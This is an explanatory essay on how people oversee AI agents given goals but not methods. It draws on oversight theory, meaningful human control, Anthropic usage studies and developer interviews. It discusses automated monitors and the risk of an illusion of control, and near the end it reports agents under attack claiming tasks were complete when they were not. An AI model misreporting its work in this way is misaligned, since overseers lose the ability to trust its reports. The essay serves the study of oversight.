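# Human oversight of AI-executed work when people set the goals but not the methods

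## Delegating work by goal instead of by method

Human oversight of AI means what people do to prevent, notice and correct an AI system's errors while the system is in use, including what they specify beforehand. Much of the thinking about it developed around systems that gave a single output, such as a credit score or a suggested diagnosis, which a person could accept or reject. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning and taking actions, such as running software, sending messages or making payments, so people have fewer chances to accept or reject what it does. In delegation by goal, whoever assigns the work states the wanted result and its limits, and the agent chooses the method, meaning the steps, tools and intermediate choices it uses to get there. The supervisor is the person who sets the agent's goal, oversees its work and has to answer for it.

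At a hypothetical wholesale company, the accounts manager uses an AI agent to handle 4,000 supplier invoices a month. The agent matches each invoice to an order, queries the supplier when the two differ, and schedules the payment. The manager told the agent what the company wanted and receives a schedule of payments, but has never seen how the agent decides whether an invoice matches an order or when a query is worth sending. Checking every invoice for two minutes would take about 133 hours a month, which is most of a full-time job and would leave little reason to use the agent.

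### From goal to result

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's run into three phases. In the specification phase, a person defines the task and its constraints. In the action phase, the agent plans, breaks the goal into subgoals and uses software tools. In the inspection phase, the run ends with a result or a failure, and the person can review what happened and change the instructions for the next run.

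Most of the work the manager never sees happens in the middle phase. Suppose a supplier bills for 500 boxes, the order was for 500, and the warehouse recorded 480. The agent might search for a second delivery, write to the supplier, pay for 480 boxes or hold the whole invoice. The instruction to pay suppliers correctly and on time does not determine which it should do. Choices like these are hard to oversee, according to Baum and colleagues, because the stakes of each may be low while the cumulative consequences are severe. If the agent lets through a single £3 overcharge, it hardly matters, but the same overcharge on every invoice would cost the company £12,000 a month. Approving each action would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Baum and colleagues argue that reviewing only the overall pattern is too coarse, because some harms can be recognised only after they have happened.

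Work like this involves four distinct kinds of decision. The purpose is what the work is for and what result would serve it. The limits are what the agent may not do, spend or touch, and when it has to stop and ask. The method is how the agent does the work. Acceptance is the judgment that the result is good enough to use, which for the accounts manager means releasing the money. When people delegate by goal, they hand the method to the agent and keep the other three decisions, at least in principle.

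In practice, choosing a method often means making decisions about goals too. An agent that holds every disputed invoice until the supplier replies will rarely overpay, but it will often pay late. It has in effect decided how much the company values its cash against the goodwill of its suppliers. If the manager never raised that question and never sees the method, the agent may have made this decision without anyone at the company knowing.

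### Older forms of the arrangement

People delegated work by goal long before they could delegate to AI. Engineers, managers, soldiers and economists each worked out how to do it, with different assumptions about whoever receives the task.

The engineering version is supervisory control, which the engineer Thomas Sheridan developed for people who direct automated machinery such as aircraft and power plants. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) traces the term to an analogy with human staff, who turn a supervisor's general directives into detailed actions and report back in summary. The supervisor has five functions: to plan what the computer should do and when it should stop; to teach, or "instruct" in the paper's wording, by programming the plan into the computer; to monitor the automatic operation and make small adjustments; to intervene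 to stop a task, start another or deal with an emergency; and to learn from the experience how to improve the next plan. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) also lists separately the need to discover when the computer fails or completes its task. This should be a separate item for AI agents too, because a failed piece of office work can look just like a completed one. In this tradition, the machine carries out what someone taught it. As Baum and colleagues describe the scheme, the supervisor plans how to do the task as well as what to do, and the setting is a physical process with a clear ground truth, where the supervisor can establish whether things are going well. The accounts manager, by contrast, has not planned the method and has no instrument that shows whether a payment schedule is right.

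In business, the classic statement of this idea is management by objectives, which the management writer Peter Drucker set out in the 1950s. In *Management by Objectives and Self-Control*, Drucker argued that every manager, from the head of the company down to the foreman, needs clear objectives that set out the performance the manager's own unit must produce. The company also makes clear which behaviour and methods it bars as "unethical, unprofessional, or unsound". Within those limits, Drucker held, managers must be free to decide what they have to do. He wanted objectives to replace domination from above with self-control, so the scheme depends on people who can direct and correct their own work. They must also already have a fair idea of what their profession regards as unsound, because no company could write all of that down. A new accounts clerk, for example, learns this from training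 and colleagues.

The U.S. Army delegates by goal under an approach called mission command, which descends from the German *Auftragstaktik* (literally "mission-type tactics"), a product of Prussian reforms after Napoleon's victory at Jena. According to the Army's *Mission Command* (2019), the commander gives a subordinate a clearly defined goal, the resources for it and a time frame, and the subordinate plans and acts freely within the commander's intent. An American field regulation of 1905 already instructed officers to stress the object and "leave open the means to be employed" when they could not foresee the circumstances. Armies gave subordinates this freedom because those in the field often understood the battle better than the general staff did. Under *Auftragstaktik*, subordinates had to adapt to what they saw even if that meant breaking earlier orders. This approach requires subordinates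 who are competent, trained to make decisions independently and used to a common way of operating, and commanders delegate according to their judgment of each one's abilities and experience. Commanders also keep some decisions for themselves. Under Army doctrine, they can delegate authority but not responsibility, and they remain accountable for what their subordinates do.

Principal-agent theory, from economics, assumes less trust. It describes an "agent" who acts on behalf of a "principal" and knows things the principal does not. For example, a shop owner cannot see how hard a travelling salesman works, and so may pay him by commission. As Baum and colleagues summarise the theory, the principal's main tools are a specification of authorised actions, reporting mechanisms, and constraints that make it possible to detect and correct deviations. All of these tools can be used with AI agents,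 but the theory's assumption that the agent has interests of its own, which the principal must bring into line through incentives, fits AI agents less well. Baum and colleagues replace conflicting interests with misalignment and drift, meaning that an AI agent may have inherited or developed dispositions that diverge from what its principal set down. Incentives such as commission are not an obvious remedy for such dispositions.

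Baum and colleagues regard the contrast with human staff as the most important one. A manager can ask a subordinate "do you see why this matters" and correct a misunderstanding in conversation. Staff also learn from such conversations about plans, values and duties that nobody wrote into the assignment, along with the habits of their profession and the organisation's unwritten knowledge. Baum and colleagues argue that an AI agent has no such professional upbringing and that nothing guarantees a conversation will change its underlying dispositions, so people have to make the reasons behind the task explicit beforehand. This is perhaps a little overstated. A model trained on a great deal of text about accounting will have absorbed much of what any clerk knows, and it can certainly answer the manager's question well. But it will not have learned from that text that this company pays one small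 supplier early because the supplier nearly went out of business last year. A good answer from an agent is also weaker evidence than the same answer from a clerk with ten years' service, because the manager has had time to compare the clerk's words with their conduct.

### In, on and over the loop

Discussions of automation usually describe a person's place in relation to a "loop", a cycle of decision and action. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA that sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. A human in the loop takes a direct part in the process. For example, a weapon with a human in the loop uses force only on a human command. A human on the loop oversees a process that runs by itself and can override it. People who are absent from the process altogether are off the loop, or out of it.

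Baum and colleagues take the newer term "over the loop" from a taxonomy by Singh and Szajnfarber. A human over the loop controls the system's goals and constraints, mainly before the system acts. Baum and colleagues develop this into "anticipatory oversight". They do not mean it to replace watching and intervening, since people also set in advance the conditions under which the agent must call them in. An accounts manager who approved every payment would be in the loop, one who watched payments go out, ready to stop them, would be on it, and one who set the payment rules in January and revised them in February would be over it.

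Which of these labels applies depends on how the loop is defined. DiNapoli, a U.S. Army lawyer who wants the Department of Defense to stop using them, gives the example of adaptive cruise control. A driver who steers and switches the system on is in the loop if the loop is driving the car, but on the loop if it is only keeping speed and distance. By the same reasoning, the accounts manager is in the loop of the monthly payment run, which can't proceed without a signature, and over the loop of any single invoice. DiNapoli notes that Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, counts a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop. DiNapoli's other complaint, that the labels contain no standard for how good the human involvement has to be, seems more serious.

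Some weapons already in service leave the choice of target to the machine. Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons, describes sensor-fused munitions in *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum for diplomats. A commander positions the search area shortly before launch and has no further say over the target. The munition strikes the first object that fits its programmed parameters, such as the heat signature of a combat vehicle's engine, and a tractor or a school bus might fit them too. The commander has some control because the area is small and the time short, so they can be expected to know what else is there. The invoice agent also works from indicators, such as a matching order number or a familiar supplier name, which a false invoice may share, but it covers every supplier the company has and runs all year.

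The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, credits Article 36 with coining it. The British government had promised that weapons would always be under human control. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) replied that a human would always set certain parameters of the mission, and that this alone was "clearly not sufficient human control". Article 36 wanted operators to have adequate information about the target and its surroundings, to start each attack by a positive action, and to be accountable for the outcome. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, added that someone who presses a fire button on a computer's cue, without clarity or awareness, has no substantive control.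 States have yet to agree on binding rules, and in November 2026 they extended their talks to 2028, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, follows the idea into automated driving and healthcare, where it means control by people who are not themselves operating the system. Philosophers have given it two conditions, tracking and tracing. The accounts manager sets parameters beforehand and then approves what a computer proposes, and the weapons papers treat these two acts as insufficient on their own. A company can often recover a mistaken payment, so a lower standard may be enough for ordinary work. But someone still has to say what else a manager who doesn't know the method must do to have control, and whether that control should apply to each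 payment, the monthly run or the agent's whole way of working.

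## What people still decide and do

In principle, people who delegate by goal let the agent choose the method but still decide what the work is for, what limits apply and whether to accept the result. Most of the evidence on what they still decide in practice comes from software development, where agents have had their most visible effect so far. Much of it also comes from one company, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and sells Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software.

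### Decisions in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In each turn of a session, the user writes a prompt (an instruction) and Claude responds by reading files, editing code or running commands. A typical session has about four turns. In just over half of the sessions, people used Claude to write, fix or test code. In the rest, they used it to run existing software, plan changes, analyse data or produce documents.

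Anthropic had a model read each transcript, list every meaningful decision, and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. The model also classified each decision as planning or execution. Planning decisions cover the task, the general approach and the standard for calling the work finished. Execution decisions cover details such as the files to edit, the code, the programming language and the commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and about 20% of the execution decisions.

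So people did hand over most of the method, and Claude also made about 30% of the planning decisions. But Anthropic's two categories do not quite match the line between goal and method. Planning includes the choice of approach, so a user who tells Claude to speed up a web page by storing copies of it is counted as making a planning decision, although the instruction is about method. Limits have no category of their own. The count also doesn't measure how much each decision matters. Whether to delete old customer records or archive them could appear as one execution decision among dozens, even if it is the only one the owner of the business would care about.

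Claude took about 10 actions per prompt on average, and sometimes more than 100. It took about eight when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. People who leave the planning to the agent therefore have fewer chances to correct it.

### What expertise adds

The model also rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round. The rating applies to the task, not the user's profession. In Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never used the programming language Python counts as an expert at the task because they tell Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notice the unusual case the script gets wrong at the end of the month.

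In a typical novice session, each prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in a typical expert session. Some of this gap is because experts do different work. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of task, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the expertise scale went with about 9% more actions, or roughly 40% more from bottom to top.

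Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the model judged that the user had achieved their goal and the transcript contained evidence of it, such as passing tests, saved changes that matched the task, or the user's explicit confirmation. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher did so in 28–33%. On the looser measure of at least partial success, the figures were 77% and 91–92%. The difference was larger in sessions that ran into trouble, where novices gave up without any code to show for it 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

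Occupation mattered less. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of their sessions, compared with about 26% for people in other jobs. When Anthropic looked only at sessions that produced code, the figures were 34% and 29%, and each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of the software group. Managers did slightly better than software engineers. They may be better at directing an agent, or just more inclined to tell Claude that it has done what they asked, which counts as evidence of success.

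These results are encouraging for a supervisor such as the accounts manager, who knows what a correct payment looks like but could not write the software that makes it. Most of the gain came between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working knowledge of the subject may be enough.

Anthropic could not observe what happened after a session ended, so a program that passed its tests and failed a week later still counts as a success. The link between expertise and verified success may also partly result from how they were measured, because asking Claude to run tests raises a user's expertise rating and also produces the test results that make a success verifiable. The looser measure of success is less prone to this problem and shows the same pattern, but both measures depend on one model's reading of the transcript. Anthropic reports that its classifiers agreed with a stronger model on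 a majority of sessions, which is a fairly low bar, and that sessions may be too long and complex for people to label reliably.

The study also leaves out non-interactive use, in which nobody prompts the agent as it works. Anthropic says such use makes up a substantial share of activity. People presumably decide less in those runs, so the 70% figure probably overstates how much of the planning people do across all uses of the agent.

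### How developers oversee their agents

Transcripts show who made a decision, but not how people prepare an agent or what they do with its work afterwards. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about both, for an hour each, in July and August 2025. All three researchers and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft. Most of the 17 developers had at least seven years' programming experience and used agents every day. They described four forms of oversight work.

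Before the agent started work, developers controlled it through settings and standing instructions. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another constantly revised a file of background instructions about the project and called it "the most important asset". Others kept the default settings, and several felt they had little control over how the agent worked, whatever they did.

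In joint planning, the developer and the agent drafted a plan together and broke the task into small pieces that the developer could test separately. Some developers told the agent which approach to use, and one personally wrote the crucial piece of code whenever the agent's plan missed the point. These developers settled much of the method before the agent started, so they were not delegating purely by goal. One had learned to do this after an agent made an important technical decision in one part of a project and a different one hours later. It was hard to know how much detail the agent needed, and when supplying it took more effort than the agent saved.

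The developers rarely monitored the agent while it worked. Most never set out to read its reasoning during a run, and the rest skimmed it. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. Correcting an agent halfway through often failed, so one developer would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Monitoring and intervening were central to the supervisor's job in Sheridan's scheme for automated machinery, but these developers had moved most of that effort to before and after the run.

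The developers talked most about reviewing the agent's code after it was written, which they did more thoroughly when more was at stake. One read and approved every line that went into a larger system, because colleagues would rely on this developer's knowledge of how it worked when making decisions. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Developers found the agent's code harder to review than their own because they had not written it, and after each correction they felt they had to review all of it again in case the agent had changed something else.

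To get through all this, they took shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, and checked the plan instead of the code.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to look at the code at all.
- They ran an eye over summaries, file lists and explanations for anything that looked out of place.
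- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language that was new to them a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it "looked legit".

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, and it is hard to see how anyone could review so much code without them. But some are better than others. A test checks what the program does, at least in the cases someone thought to include. A plan shows only what the agent intended, and the developers reported that agents deviate from their instructions. Trust in unfamiliar areas is the weakest of the four, yet a supervisor who does not know the method will need it most often. One developer gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, but agreement helps only to the extent that the agents do not make the same mistakes.

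The researchers interviewed experienced people at well-resourced companies. They asked about the time before, during and after a run, so the four forms partly reflect those questions. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, and Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that this is why the developers didn't need live monitoring.

Agents can now take on much larger tasks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures them by how long the software tasks they can complete would take a human programmer. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as three hours for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 as the interviews were ending, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released six months later. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a range from five to 66 hours. Everyday use changed more slowly. Anthropic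 found that the longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, while nearly all other turns stayed about the same length. Still, a developer who gives an agent a day's work at once can no longer make up for not watching it by keeping tasks small, and will have much more to review at the end.

### The human share moves upwards

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares Claude's work at the company to the stages of an engineer's career. A junior engineer gets a specified task, such as repairing an export button. A more experienced engineer gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and works out the method. The most senior people decide which problems the team should work on. By Anthropic's account, Claude has reached the middle stage in engineering, where people supply the goal but no longer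 need to supply the method. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase. Its success rate on the most open-ended tasks, as judged by another Claude model, was 76%, up 50 percentage points in six months.

In a study that Anthropic published in April 2026, people chose the research problem and wrote the scoring rules, and Claude agents designed every experiment themselves. The problem, an open one in AI safety, was roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Scores measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. The result did not transfer cleanly to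 models of the size Anthropic deploys.

Anthropic then tested a higher-level decision, what to try next in an investigation. It selected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour in real research sessions from early 2026. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. It rated the model's suggestion better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

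Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so this does not mean that Claude chooses better than researchers in general. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. That figure is also hard to interpret, because a strong move leaves little room for a better one. The rise from 51% to 64% on the first set of moments is more informative, and it took only about five months. But the models were choosing a step in an investigation whose aim a researcher had already set, so the test concerns the most demanding part of the method more than the goal.

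In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced regular figures on the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs. Claude "led" 26% of that work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives the starting point as 1% in March.

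Anthropic counted AI as having "led" work at AL4 on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would also identify the problem, decide what work it required and put the solution into use with no person involved. Mint reports that Anthropic found no work at that level. The 26% is therefore close to delegation by goal, since people largely left the method to AI but still wrote the prompt and supervised.

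Anthropic derived the estimate from its own internal records, including workplace Slack messages, and outsiders have few ways to check it. From August to October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Globaia's summary of the findings, the speed-up came mainly from AI that assisted researchers, and AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. More generally, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in *When AI Builds AI* that public information on the subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

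### Whether goals will stay with people

A fair amount of evidence suggests that people will still set the goals if AI takes over the methods. Claude Code users made most of the planning decisions, and Anthropic itself reports large gaps in Claude's judgment about which goals to choose. Agents also do worse on ordinary work than their test scores suggest. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the group tried six models, including the leading ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, on real tasks from its own staff, and none met its standard for an employee. The gap between test scores and ordinary work may exist partly because, as Lee points out, most tests use well-defined tasks, while at work it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, and the goal can change along the way.

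Most of the contrary evidence concerns the direction of change. Anthropic considers the objection that choosing problems is the most important part of research, and replies that good research judgment may be one more ability that AI systems lack for a time and then acquire. It also argues that most progress comes from small steps that require few major choices of direction. The results on next steps partly support this, though they come from a company with a commercial interest in the answer. People also don't seem to withhold work from AI just because it is important. Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that researchers found people delegating consequential tasks in more than half of about 250,000 conversations with Claude.

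People will probably keep the right to adopt goals for longer than they keep the work of thinking them up, because there is little reason to think they will always be better at coming up with good ones. An agent that has handled thousands of invoices might notice before the accounts manager does that the company should pay its smallest suppliers early. But the decision to spend the company's cash this way still belongs to its managers, because they have the authority to make it, even if the agent's judgment is better than theirs. How much this right matters will depend on whether they ever turn a proposal down. At Anthropic, employees working with the models already produce far more ideas than the company can pursue, so choosing among them has become a larger part of the job.

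### The roles that remain

The people around an agent fill six roles, and in a small office one person may fill all of them. AI already does part of the work in several. A Claude reviewer reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code, and Anthropic estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Human review has still become a bottleneck there because Claude writes code faster than people can read it. Automated monitors also screen the actions of the company's agents, about 30,000 of which were at work at any one time in August 2026. Mint reports that the monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that people receive about 50 of the most serious. The person who answers for the result can hand over much of the work in the other five roles but must still answer for it, as Army commanders do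 under mission command.

The software examples below come from Dhanorkar and colleagues and Anthropic. The accounting examples mostly continue the case of the wholesale company.

| Role | Example from software | Example from accounting |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-setter: states the wanted result and what counts as done | An engineer asks an agent to find out why a network slows down under heavy load | The accounts manager asks for every supplier to receive the right amount by the due date |
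| Limit-setter: states what the agent may not do and when it must stop | A developer lists things the agent must never delete | The manager caps the size of a single payment and forbids changes to suppliers' bank details |
| Approver: agrees to a plan or action before it takes effect | A developer goes through the agent's plan before it writes any code | The manager signs the monthly payment run |
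| Exception handler: deals with cases the agent cannot or should not settle | A developer stops an agent that has gone off course, rewrites the prompt and starts again | A clerk decides what to pay when the supplier bills for 500 boxes and the warehouse recorded 480 |
| Checker: judges whether the finished work is good enough | A developer reads every changed line before it goes into a larger system | An accountant finds the unusual case that a reconciliation script got wrong at the end of the month |
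| Answerable person: explains what happened and why | A developer explains the code to colleagues whose own decisions rely on it | The manager explains a wrong payment to the supplier and the auditor |

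## Whether control without knowledge of methods is meaningful

The accounts manager at the wholesale company tells the agent what result the company wants, caps the payments, signs the monthly run and answers to the auditor, all without knowing how the agent decides that an invoice matches an order. Whether this amounts to control depends partly on what "not knowing the method" means. A supervisor might lack any of four things:

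- Knowledge of every step. The manager would have to follow each search, comparison and email behind 4,000 invoices a month.
- Knowledge of the kind of method and its side effects. The manager might know, for example, that the agent matches invoices by order number and supplier name, and that it holds disputed ones until the supplier replies, which makes some payments late.
- Knowledge of where the system fails. The agent might be reliable on single deliveries but sometimes pay twice when a supplier splits an order.
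- The ability to find out on demand. If the auditor asks why the company paid a certain invoice, the manager, or someone the manager can call on, can establish the reason from records.

Control can be meaningful without knowledge of every step, but it is hard to see how it could be meaningful without some of each of the other three. Even the writers least concerned about methods require them. How much a supervisor needs depends on what harm the agent could do and whether anyone could undo it.

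### Tracking and tracing

The most influential account of meaningful human control is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), which builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose phobia stops them from going outside to help a stranger fails the first requirement, and someone acting under brainwashing fails the second. The paper treats an autonomous system as part of the process by which people act, and turns the two requirements into conditions called tracking and tracing.

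Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the situation. The definition of "respond" is based on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For Nozick, a person knows something only if it is true, they believe it, they would not believe it if it were false, and they would believe it if it were true. Similarly, a system tracks a reason if a change in the reason would change its behavior. It must also track the facts that bear on the reason, such as whether children are present at a military target.

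A good record does not prove that a system meets the condition, because the condition concerns what would happen in other circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs, apparently without error. It was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, and would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. An invoice agent that relies on familiar supplier names has the same fault. It may pay correctly for years and then pay a false invoice sent under one of those names.

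Tracking is a property of the system, so it seems not to require anyone to know anything. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) compares it to the mercury in a thermometer, which responds to temperature but not humidity. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also want the system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive, so someone has to be able to show that it is. The tester doesn't need to know every step, since showing the program a husky in the snow would expose the fault, but does have to suspect that the background matters, which takes some idea of what kind of method the program might be using.

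Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them accountable for those effects. The idea comes from cases such as that of a drunk driver, who has lost control by the time of the crash but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink.

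The same person has to meet both parts of the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept the responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Neither group satisfies tracing, because each meets only one part of it. The same could happen between the accounts manager and the company that sells the invoice agent.

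Tracing requires knowledge of a system's capabilities and effects, which is different from knowledge of the steps it takes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon's list of what a general should consider before using an autonomous weapon. It includes the weapon's range and accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff could deactivate it at once, whether the enemy could tamper with it, and how well its operators are trained. None of these items concerns how the weapon computes its target. Even so, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can assess everything on the list in practice.

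A person can also be "in a position to understand" by being able to find out when needed, or by relying on other people. A pilot depends on engineers and inspectors for the system that steers the aircraft away from collisions. But before flying, the pilot has to check, or have someone check, that the system will allow them to do what a pilot ought to do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven infer that designers must not make such checks unduly difficult.

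*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) sets a stricter standard, arguing that people must understand how the system makes its decisions because otherwise they cannot intervene effectively. A counterexample is the pilot who can override a collision-avoidance system without being able to explain its calculations. The pilot only needs to know when the system is likely to be wrong, for instance because the other aircraft is plainly not following its own system's instructions.

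### Proximal and distal reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open which reasons a system should track. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later ordered reasons on a scale from proximal to distal (described in Veluwenkamp 2022). Proximal reasons are simpler and usually closer in time to the action, while distal reasons are the plans, values and duties behind it. When a self-driving car steers right, for example, the reasons might range from the driver's intention to leave the motorway, through the plan to go home and the broader plan to get to bed early, to the general goal of doing well at work. Baum and colleagues point out that a car can respond perfectly to proximal reasons, such as the need to slow down or give way, and still fail to track the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

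People who delegate by goal have few proximal reasons for the agent to track. The accounts manager has no intention about the 2,317th invoice of the month, but wants suppliers to trust the company and the auditor to find nothing wrong. If the manager controls the agent, it must be because the agent tracks distal reasons like these.

Baum and colleagues use the case of a secretary agent to show how an agent's decisions can fail to reflect what its user values. The agent handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group, drafting replies, arranging meetings and declining low-priority requests. Each refusal is defensible because the slot is taken, the person is unfamiliar or the topic is marginal. But students tend to ask at short notice, when journalists and collaborators have already filled the diary, so over the week the refusals fall mostly on students who want supervision.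 The head of the group regards mentoring as one of the main duties of the job and would reject this pattern on reflection.

Suppose the agent receives 40 requests in a week, ten of them from students, and declines eight of the students' requests (80%) and six of the other 30 (20%). Someone who read all 14 refusals, with the agent's full reasoning, might find nothing to correct, while someone who saw only the two percentages would notice the problem. Knowing every step is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for control. The head of the group needs to know what kind of method the agent uses and what side effects it has, which here means how the agent sets priorities and whom that tends to exclude.

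### What an effective supervisor needs

Tracking and tracing do not establish whether a particular supervisor can do anything useful. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) address this question in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, and argue that a person overseeing a system is effective if and only if they meet four conditions.

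Causal power means the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a procedure in which nobody considers what the overseer says. An accounts manager's signature is a pseudo-option if the company always releases the payments whether or not the manager signs. An overseer can have causal power without knowing the AI's methods, but has to know enough to tell a real option from a pseudo-option.

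An overseer has epistemic access when they know enough about the situation in which they have to decide. This may include knowing what the system is doing, its state, the risks and benefits, how to intervene, and which of the possible effects would be best. Some risks are recognisable only to someone who knows the relevant social or cultural norms. Overseers may be unsure or even ignorant about parts of the situation, as long as they know enough to achieve their objectives.

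Self-control is the ability to decide on any available course of action and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. Such a supervisor might know everything about the method and still be ineffective. Self-control does not depend on understanding the system, although whoever designs the job needs to understand how human attention works.

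An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk. This requires understanding what the oversight is for, but no technical knowledge. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops, designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, but they could make good intentions more likely by making the work satisfying.

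Of the four conditions, only epistemic access depends much on knowledge of the method, and Sterz and colleagues say that how much a person needs depends on their objectives. Catching a duplicate payment before it leaves the bank takes different knowledge from treating suppliers fairly over a year. Sterz and colleagues often describe an imminent risk and an action that would avert it, which fits a factory robot better than the secretary agent, whose refusals deprive students of supervision gradually. For an agent like this, epistemic access has to include seeing patterns across its decisions, and causal power has to include being able to change its instructions for next week.

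Sterz and colleagues also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough for moral responsibility. If, as they suggest, all three are necessary too, a company cannot make an uninformed supervisor morally responsible for an agent just by giving them the title. The section "Who answers when the work goes wrong" discusses whether that supervisor may still owe others an explanation.

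### Whether goals, limits and inspection can suffice

Baum and colleagues argue that people can control an agent without watching it. The principal (whoever the agent acts for) writes down purposes, limits, the considerations that matter and when to refer a case to a person, then revises these terms after inspecting the agent's work. ("Stating the goal and its limits" covers what such a document should contain.) For example, the head of the research group may realize only after seeing whom the agent turned away that the terms should have put students first.

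Baum and colleagues' form of control still requires a good deal of knowledge about methods. People need not know every step, but they must be able to find out how the system acted and why. The system must keep enough of the reasoning behind each action for someone to reconstruct how it relates to the written terms. It must also reveal patterns across many actions, in a form the principal can read. A system that produces a million justifications fails, even if each one is correct, because no human can read them all. Baum and colleagues conclude that people should put off using a system that cannot meet these requirements.

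Baum and colleagues consider the objection that their requirements could create an illusion of control. A company might write the document, hold the inspections and file the records without affecting what the agent does. They reply that the requirements make the illusion easier to recognise, but concede that they do not prevent it. Their definition of tracking suggests a simple test. Suppose some small suppliers have been waiting more than 14 days for payment, and the accounts manager instructs the agent to pay small suppliers within 14 days. If next month's payments look the same as before, the document is not affecting what the agent does.

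Baum and colleagues cite two findings that give reason for caution. In one study, language models judged neatly packaged ethical cases well but struggled to pick out the morally relevant features among other details, as in a real inbox. In a test of working agents under attack, some agents reported that a task was complete when the system showed it wasn't, which an inspector relying on their reports would have missed.

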